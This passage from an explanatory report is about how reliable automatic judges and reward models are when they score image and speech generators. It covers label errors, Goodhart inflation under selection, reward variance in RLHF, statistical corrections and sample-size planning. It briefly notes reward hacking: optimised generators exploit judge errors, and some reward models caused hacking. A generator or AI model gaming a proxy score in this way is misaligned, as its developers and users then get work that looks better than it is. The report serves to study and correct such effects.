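The measured change for LCM was only 0.054. The human check can't rule out an extra error of ten points on LCM's images, so labelling errors could account for the whole change, although people's own labels also showed a small one. The measured change for Turbo was 0.254, far more than such an error would create, so that comparison holds even if the errors are unequal.

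GenOlympiad leaves a task out of a generator's average score when the judge fails to mark the evidence, which happened more often for weaker generators. The rank correlation between a generator's score and the rate of these failures was −0.92. Each generator's average therefore covers a different set of tasks. If the objects that are hard to mark are also often wrong, the averages make weaker generators look better than they are. Hu and colleagues point out that an object may also be hard to mark just because something is in front of it.

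GenOlympiad also shows that accurate labels can miss part of what users want. GPT-6 Astra, which draws by writing code for a web page, met every requirement in 40.5% of scored tasks, compared with 23.9% for Nano Banana Pro, the best of the dedicated image generators. But GPT-4.1 rated Nano Banana Pro's images as more attractive, at 5.08 out of 10 against 4.61, so GPT-6 Astra might suit someone who needs an accurate diagram better than someone designing a poster. The human check of the judge included only images from text-to-image models, so the judge's accuracy on pictures drawn with code is unknown.

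A score may still predict something its labels don't measure. GenOlympiad scores correlate strongly with rankings from public sites where people choose the image they prefer, probably because newer generators tend to improve in both respects. However, Nano Banana Pro leads the image generators on GenOlympiad but is only in the middle of those rankings. Similarly, a reward for correct transcription made CosyVoice 2 sound more natural to listeners but flattened the Korean call-centre voice.

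Even mild optimisation can inflate a score. Yin and colleagues generated up to 128 images of each object with a faster generator and kept the 32 whose colour labels best matched the original generator's. They then measured how much this selection reduced the change in colours from the original generator.

| Faster generator | Reduction by the judge used for selection | Reduction by another vision-language model | Reduction by human labels |
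|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 14.8% | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| DMD2 | 16.8% | 13.9% | 11.7% |
| FLUX | 44.8% | 38.2% | 35.1% |

All three measurements show an improvement, but the human figures are only 70% to 78% as large as the first judge's. Regressional Goodhart predicts this gap, because the selection favours images whose colours the judge has mislabelled in their favour. The gap could also be partly chance, since the uncertainty ranges for the human figures include the judge's. The judge's judgements still carried over well enough to guide a real improvement, as GSRM's did when people preferred the speech model trained with it.

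### What does each use demand?

Reporting that 80% of clips sound angry requires the classifier's rate to match the true share, while comparing two voices only requires the classifier to rank them correctly. Filtering and best-of-n selection depend on its judgements of individual clips, and reinforcement learning needs scores that move the generator toward better outputs.

A simple formula shows how the first two can come apart. If a judge wrongly passes a share a of bad outputs and wrongly fails a share b of good ones, a system with a share p of good outputs gets the score

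a + (1 − a − b) · p.

Suppose three voices sound angry in 40%, 60% and 80% of their clips, and a classifier mislabels 20% of the angry clips and 20% of the others. It will label 44%, 56% and 68% of the clips as angry. The voices are still in the right order, but all three rates are wrong and the differences between them are two fifths smaller than they should be.

The opposite can happen too, as the results for NegT2IBench's 600 images show. People accepted 34.3% of the images.

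| Evaluator | Share accepted | Bad images passed | Good images failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.5% | 32 | 37 |
| NegT2IBench | 36.8% | 46 | 31 |
| VQAScore | 32.7% | 62 | 72 |

VQAScore's overall success rate is closer to the human rate than NegT2IBench's is, even though VQAScore misjudged 134 images and NegT2IBench misjudged 77. VQAScore wrongly accepted about as many images as it wrongly rejected, so the errors nearly cancelled out. A developer who reported VQAScore's success rate for this collection would be off by less than two percentage points. But if the developer used VQAScore as a filter, 32% of the images that reached users would be bad.

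As with GenEval, the errors cancel only for some mixtures of good and bad images. NegT2IBench passed 11.7% of bad images and failed 15.0% of good ones, so at those rates a generator with 80% good images would score about 70%. The error rates also vary. One generator scored 0.5% on prompts with four statements, which would be impossible if the benchmark always passed 11.7% of bad images.

GenEval's errors also seem to depend on the type of prompt. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check images that GenEval had marked as incorrect. GPT-5.5 accepted 29 of the 41 images from colour prompts (71%) and 161 of the 186 from other prompts (87%). A correction worked out on one set of prompts may therefore be wrong for another.

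Ranking systems is usually easier than judging single outputs, because random errors average out over many images. Yin and colleagues compared human and automatic rankings of six faster generators by how much their colours had changed, and found a correlation of 0.943 on a second set of 1,000 images. With only six generators, the true correlation could be as low as 0.543. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also report in *UniGenBench++* that automatic rankings of image generators closely match human ones. Such rankings can't reliably order generators whose scores are very close. NegT2IBench's top three generators are within 1.1 points of each other, and chance alone can move each score by about 0.7 points.

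For single outputs, even the choice of measure can change which judge looks best. NegT2IBench had a higher Kendall rank correlation with human scores than Qwen3-VL-32B (0.651 against 0.633), but it had a lower Spearman correlation (0.728 against 0.765) and ordered fewer pairs of images correctly (91.7% against 94.7%). Its higher Kendall correlation may come from how ties are treated. Ties are common because both NegT2IBench and the annotators score an image by the share of requirements it meets. The share of correctly ordered pairs is probably more relevant for best-of-n selection.

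### Can a less accurate reward model train a better generator?

A classifier can rank outputs correctly and still be a poor reward for training. Suppose one classifier gives a good, a middling and a poor clip scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Another gives them 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, which puts the last two in the wrong order. Both correctly pick out the best clip. In ordinary reinforcement learning, however, the first classifier's scores differ too little to change the generator much, while the second's push it strongly towards producing clips like the good one.

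Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did. They trained small T5 models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and found the same pattern for all three. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 44% to 77%, depending on the task and how long each had been trained.

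This evidence is fairly weak. The reward models that graded the answers were only about 70% to 78% accurate. The search also covered many combinations of reward model and training length, so even if accuracy helped on average, the best result could easily have come from a less accurate reward model by chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate models gave more varied rewards, which encouraged the language model to explore. Their results for relevance and completeness fit this explanation, but for factuality the best reward model gave less varied rewards. They tested only one dataset and one type of reward model.

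Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, provide a clearer explanation. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward r over the answers y that the generator currently gives to a prompt x:

Var[r(x, y)], with y drawn from the generator.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so an accurate reward model can still give nearly the same reward to all the answers a generator is likely to produce. The variance of the rewards is then low, and the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

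They tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters. A large reward model supplied the "true" reward in place of people. Some of the smaller reward models learned from pairs of the language model's own answers, and others from pairs in an existing dataset. They also made a version of the true reward that kept the answers in the same order but moved their scores closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every reward by ten would raise the variance without separating the answers any better.

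| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version of the true reward trained the language model much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the rise in true reward correlated at 0.834 with reward variance and at 0.940 with the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations are based on only a handful of reward models.

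The advantage of a less accurate reward may not last. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance can also speed up training towards the wrong outputs. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but, because it was inaccurate, not the largest rise in the true reward. Training with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the original language model.

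The proof that an inaccurate reward can beat a perfect one assumes a simplified generator, in which training can adjust the probability of every possible answer separately and the gradients are exact. The experiments used real language models and estimated gradients and found the same pattern, but they did not include human judges. The argument does not apply to best-of-n selection, where a reward that ranks every answer correctly always gives the best result.

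Reward variance depends on the generator as well as the reward model. The same reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. In the second experiment, the reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward was not the same for every language model. Accuracy on a standard dataset can be misleading for a similar reason. Of the learned reward models, the one trained only on the dataset's answers was the most accurate on that dataset but the least accurate on the answers it would have to score during the language model's training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination were ineffective for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

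## How can a classifier be checked on a particular generator?

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the generator's outputs without seeing the classifier's verdicts, then compare their labels with those verdicts. About 60 labels per system can reveal a large difference between systems in the classifier's errors. With a few hundred, a developer can also correct the classifier's scores, although a poor classifier may add almost nothing to the labels alone.

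### A procedure for a small team

Suppose a team wants to know which of two TTS systems sounds angry more reliably when a user asks for anger. It could take these steps:

1. Generate the same sentences with both systems, using several voices, and draw a random sample of clips from each for people to label.
2. Ask listeners which emotion they hear, without revealing the intended emotion or the system.
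3. For each system separately, calculate the classifier's sensitivity (the share of angry clips it labels angry) and specificity (the share of other clips it labels not angry).
4. Measure how often listeners disagree with each other, and compare this with how often the classifier disagrees with them.
5. Repeat the test on new clips after training a system, or selecting its outputs, to raise the classifier's score.

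The sample has to be random because a team that labels only rejected clips can't tell how many bad clips the classifier accepted. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends at least 30 labelled items per system and warns against adjusting the classifier on the same items. Even rewording a judge's prompt after reading its disagreements with the labels will make its errors look rarer than they are.

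Using several voices per system matters because a test with only one is partly a comparison of voices. Girard and colleagues found that the voices of one commercial system differed from each other about three-quarters as much as different systems did.

Listeners should choose from a list that includes "neutral" and "none of these". The session should also mix in clips with other intended emotions, since otherwise listeners will soon guess that every clip is supposed to sound angry. Girard and colleagues also played each comparison in both orders and, to catch people who weren't paying attention, added trials in which a voice told the listener which answer to give.

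The emotion named in the prompt is not a substitute for these labels, because the system may have failed to express it. A model can also match some labels without judging quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested simple models that used only the surface form of a text, such as its length, and found that they reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets used to test judges.

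Four listeners per clip are enough to compare the classifier with human disagreement. The team takes the majority judgement of three listeners on whether the clip is angry, then scores both the classifier and the fourth listener against it. If the fourth listener agrees with the majority 75% of the time and the classifier 73%, many of the classifier's errors may come from unclear clips. If the figures are 92% and 73%, the classifier is failing to detect something that people hear.

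### Two systems in the wrong order

In the following example, listeners hear anger in 80% of system A's clips and 60% of system B's. The classifier is worse at detecting A's anger than B's, perhaps because A expresses it in a tense, quiet voice that was rare in the training data.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clips that listeners hear as angry | 80% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 85% |
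| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Share the classifier labels angry | 45% | 53% |
| Corrected with error rates from human speech | 44% | 53% |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 80% | 60% |

The classifier's figure for A adds the angry clips it detects to its false alarms, which gives 0.80 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.45. The same sum for B is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.53. A developer who trusted these scores would choose B, the worse system, although only 60% of its clips are angry, compared with 80% of A's.

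Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If s is the share the classifier labels angry, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity, the true share is

p = (s + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

The developer might take the error rates from the classifier's published results on human speech, say 5% for both. The corrected shares are then 0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 44% for A and 0.48 / 0.90 ≈ 53% for B, so B still appears ahead. Using one pair of error rates for both systems shifts and stretches their scores in the same way, so it cannot reverse their order if the classifier is better than chance. With each system's own error rates, the formula gives 0.40 / 0.50 = 80% for A and 0.48 / 0.80 = 60% for B, which puts A ahead.

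*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal with real data. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions, and a third language model, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

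Using separate error rates removed the false result but left a wide interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The interval is wide because the formula divides by q₁ + q₀ − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that is no better than chance, and dividing by a small J magnifies sampling error. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

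Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, all with intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the two values of J differed by no more than chance could explain, and the two language models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded a tie.

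Many published corrections have to assume constant error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption when it uses a judge's sensitivity and specificity, measured on 164 labelled pairs, to correct the judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

### Are the corrected scores better than the labels alone?

A team that has labelled 200 random clips from each system could report the share that listeners called angry without using the classifier. That share is 80% ± 5.5 points for A and 60% ± 6.8 points for B. The classifier is worth using only if it narrows those margins.

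Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate as

[ s(1 − s)/N + (1 − p)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + p²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²,

where N is the number of clips the classifier has scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled clips that are and are not angry. With 2,000 scored clips per system, the margins are 13.4 points for A and 6.0 for B. The correction helps slightly for B, but for A the team would do much better to ignore the classifier.

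Lee and colleagues prove that when a classifier's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected score can beat the same number of human labels, even if the classifier scores an unlimited number of outputs. None of the seven language models they tested as judges of people's preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

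### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the labels to estimate the classifier's average error directly. The classifier scores a large sample of N clips without labels and a small sample of n clips with them. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xⱼ) − yⱼ],

where f is the classifier's verdict (1 for angry, 0 for not), x̃ᵢ is an unlabelled clip, xⱼ is a labelled one and yⱼ is its human label. The 95% interval is

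p̂ ± 1.96·√(σ²_f/N + σ²_(f−y)/n),

where σ²_f is the variance of the verdicts and σ²_(f−y) is the variance of the errors.

For system B, the classifier labels 53% of 2,000 unlabelled clips angry. Among 200 labelled clips, listeners hear anger in 120. The classifier misses 18 of these and wrongly flags four of the other 80, so it counts 14 too few, or 7% of the sample. The estimate is therefore 53% + 7% = 60%. The variances are 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 0.249 for the verdicts and 22/200 − 0.07² ≈ 0.105 for the errors, so the margin is

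1.96·√(0.249/2,000 + 0.105/200) ≈ 0.050.

The interval runs from 55% to 65%. Without the classifier, people would have to label about 370 clips to get the same precision, about 170 more than with it.

For system A, the same calculation gives 80% ± 7.2 points, again less precise than using the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ reduces this problem by multiplying the classifier's contribution by a weight estimated from the data. When the classifier is uninformative, the weight is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the labels.

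| Method, 200 labels per system | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 80% ± 5.5 | 60% ± 6.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each system's own error rates | 80% ± 13.4 | 60% ± 6.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80% ± 7.2 | 60% ± 5.0 |
| PPI++, with the best weight | 80% ± 5.1 | 60% ± 4.5 |

How much PPI++ can save depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the classifier's verdicts and the human labels. According to the formula that Arawjo uses, n labels are worth

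n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/T)]

labels without a classifier, where T is the total number of clips. For system B, ρ² is about 0.62 and 200 labels are worth about 455. For system A, ρ² is only 0.16 and they are worth about 234. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using, so the same classifier would pass for one system and fail for the other.

The number of labels saved also varies across real datasets. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labelled images with their method and 449 without it. For a question about gene expression, they needed 764 labelled examples with it and 900 without it.

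Prediction-powered inference doesn't require an accurate classifier, but its basic form requires that the labelled clips come at random from the same population as the others, and that nobody trained or tuned the classifier on them. Suppose 80% of system A's clips sound angry and the classifier labels 45% angry, so the team adds a correction of 35 points. The team then tries harder sentences, and only 50% of the clips sound angry. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the classifier will label 30% angry. Adding the old correction gives 65%, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide versions of prediction-powered inference for some kinds of distribution shift, including this one.

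PPI++ is usually better when a team has labelled a fresh random sample of outputs from every system. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more precise than Rogan-Gladen for yes-or-no labels, as Fiedler reports. Rogan-Gladen is more useful when a team wants to reuse error rates on a later batch from the same system and has reason to believe those rates haven't changed.

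A classifier that agrees well with people may still need a correction. Arawjo had six language models from six providers grade 860 essays on four topics, and averaged their grades. The averages agreed well with trained raters on a random sample of 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa 0.66). A standard test on the models' grades found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' grades for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had slightly overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another, and with hundreds of essays even a small bias can produce a significant result. The corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31).

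### How many labels does a comparison need?

The number depends mostly on how small a difference the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two systems, at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

n = 7.85 · [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / d²

labelled clips. The last column below assumes a classifier with a ρ² of 0.6 on both systems and a practically unlimited number of scored clips.

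| True shares | Labels per system, people only | Labels per system, with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 30 |
| 70% and 60% | 350 | 140 |
| 65% and 60% | 1,470 | 590 |
| 62% and 60% | 9,300 | 3,700 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. A human check of the two- or three-point gains common in papers that use GenEval would need thousands of images per system. A small team could check a ten-point difference. With three listeners per clip, 350 clips from each of two systems make 2,100 judgements, or about six hours of listening at ten seconds each. Comparing the two systems on the same sentences can reduce the number of clips needed, because some sentences are easier to say angrily than others. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with a software package for planning more complicated studies.

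Checking whether the classifier treats two systems differently can take fewer labels. To detect a difference in sensitivity as large as 55% versus 85%, the team needs about 33 angry clips from each system, which means labelling about 41 random clips from A and 55 from B. For a customer-service voice that sounds angry in only 5% of its clips, the team would have to label about 660.

### Choosing a held-out judge

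Most teams can't run a listening test on every version of a generator, so they often use a second automatic judge between tests. This judge is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the classifier that supplies the reward.

Agreement between the two doesn't show this. Suppose each judge is wrong about 10% of clips. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of clips and are both wrong on only 1%. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every clip and are both wrong on 10%. The second pair agrees more often, but neither judge can catch the other's errors. Judges that learned from the same recordings or labels are likely to be closer to the second pair. In the DiffRO study, the grader had supplied the reward model's emotion labels. For molecules, by contrast, one of the controls had trained on separate data.

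Recent papers vary in how independent their checks are. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) validated an image judge on 1,000 images that had not been used to design it, but the reference labels came from other models. Agreement ranged from 86% to 91% depending on which model supplied the labels, and without human labels it is unclear which reference was more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness. Human experts scored only 15 of its 54 test cases, a model calibrated on their scores labelled the rest, and every judge came from one model family.

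Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, trained image generators using a critic, a vision-language model that finds errors in an image and rewrites the prompt. Because the critic and the main judge were both Qwen models, they added a judge from another model family and an object detector.

They also looked for changes that nobody had requested. When they told the critic to put a sunset in every rewritten prompt, two existing training methods raised the share of images with sunsets from 2% to over 80%. They used a separate question to count the sunsets, because a judge that checks only for the objects named in the prompt would not penalize them.

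A team can use the clips it has already labelled to test a candidate judge. It takes the clips that the reward classifier wrongly classified as angry and checks how many of them the candidate also classifies as angry. If the candidate makes this mistake on 10% of all non-angry clips but on 70% of the ones the reward classifier got wrong, the two share a weakness and the candidate is a poor choice.

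The candidate's verdict should also change when the quality it judges changes, and stay the same otherwise. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims and asked seven language models whether each claim went beyond its evidence. The models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. For speech, the team could record the same sentence in an angry and a calm voice, which should get different verdicts, and play one recording at two volumes, which should get the same verdict.

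*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) advises choosing a quality predictor trained on speech similar to the system's output, explaining the choice, and calling the result "predicted MOS" so that readers don't mistake it for listeners' ratings.

A held-out judge also loses its independence if the team repeatedly uses it to decide which version to keep. The team then needs another judge or a new listening test.

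### Checking again after optimisation

Error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards, because training can change the features the classifier responds to. Suppose the team trains system A to raise its anger score, and the score goes from 45% to 50%. With the original error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimate of (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.50 = 90% of clips sounding angry, up from 80%. But the score would also be 50% if listeners still heard anger in 80% of clips while sensitivity had risen to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 10%. The team would need new listener labels to tell which had happened.

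If the score rose to 70%, the old error rates would imply that 130% of the clips were angry. This is impossible, so at least one of the rates must no longer apply.

The simplest test at this stage is to play listeners clips from before and after training, in random order, and ask which sounds angrier and which they prefer. The result doesn't depend on the classifier's error rates. If users will receive the best of several candidates, those selected clips are the ones to test. Repeating the comparison at several points during training shows whether people still hear an improvement as the classifier's score rises.

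### Failures that a random sample can miss

A fault that occurs in one clip out of 500 has a 67% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 200. Even if listeners find no faulty clips among the 200, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Best-of-n selection can then make the fault far more common, as in the example of the buzzing clips.

The team should therefore also listen to the highest-scoring clips and to those on which two judges disagree. It should leave these clips out of the error-rate calculation because they aren't a random sample. Even these checks may miss failures that an optimiser could find. The badly degraded clips with high UTMOS scores came from a deliberate search, and a sample of ordinary clips might never have included one.

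Collecting more labels won't help if listeners are asked the wrong question. In the customer-service study by Girard and colleagues, the ranking of the systems depended on what listeners were asked to judge. One system, Rime, had a 68% chance of beating an average system on human-likeness, but only a 49% chance when listeners chose whom they would rather talk to. Google's chance rose from 33% to 49%. When choosing whom to talk to, listeners preferred synthetic voices to the actors in 36% of trials, nearly twice as often as when judging human-likeness. A classifier that predicts judgements of human-likeness perfectly could therefore still lead a company to choose a voice that its customers like less.
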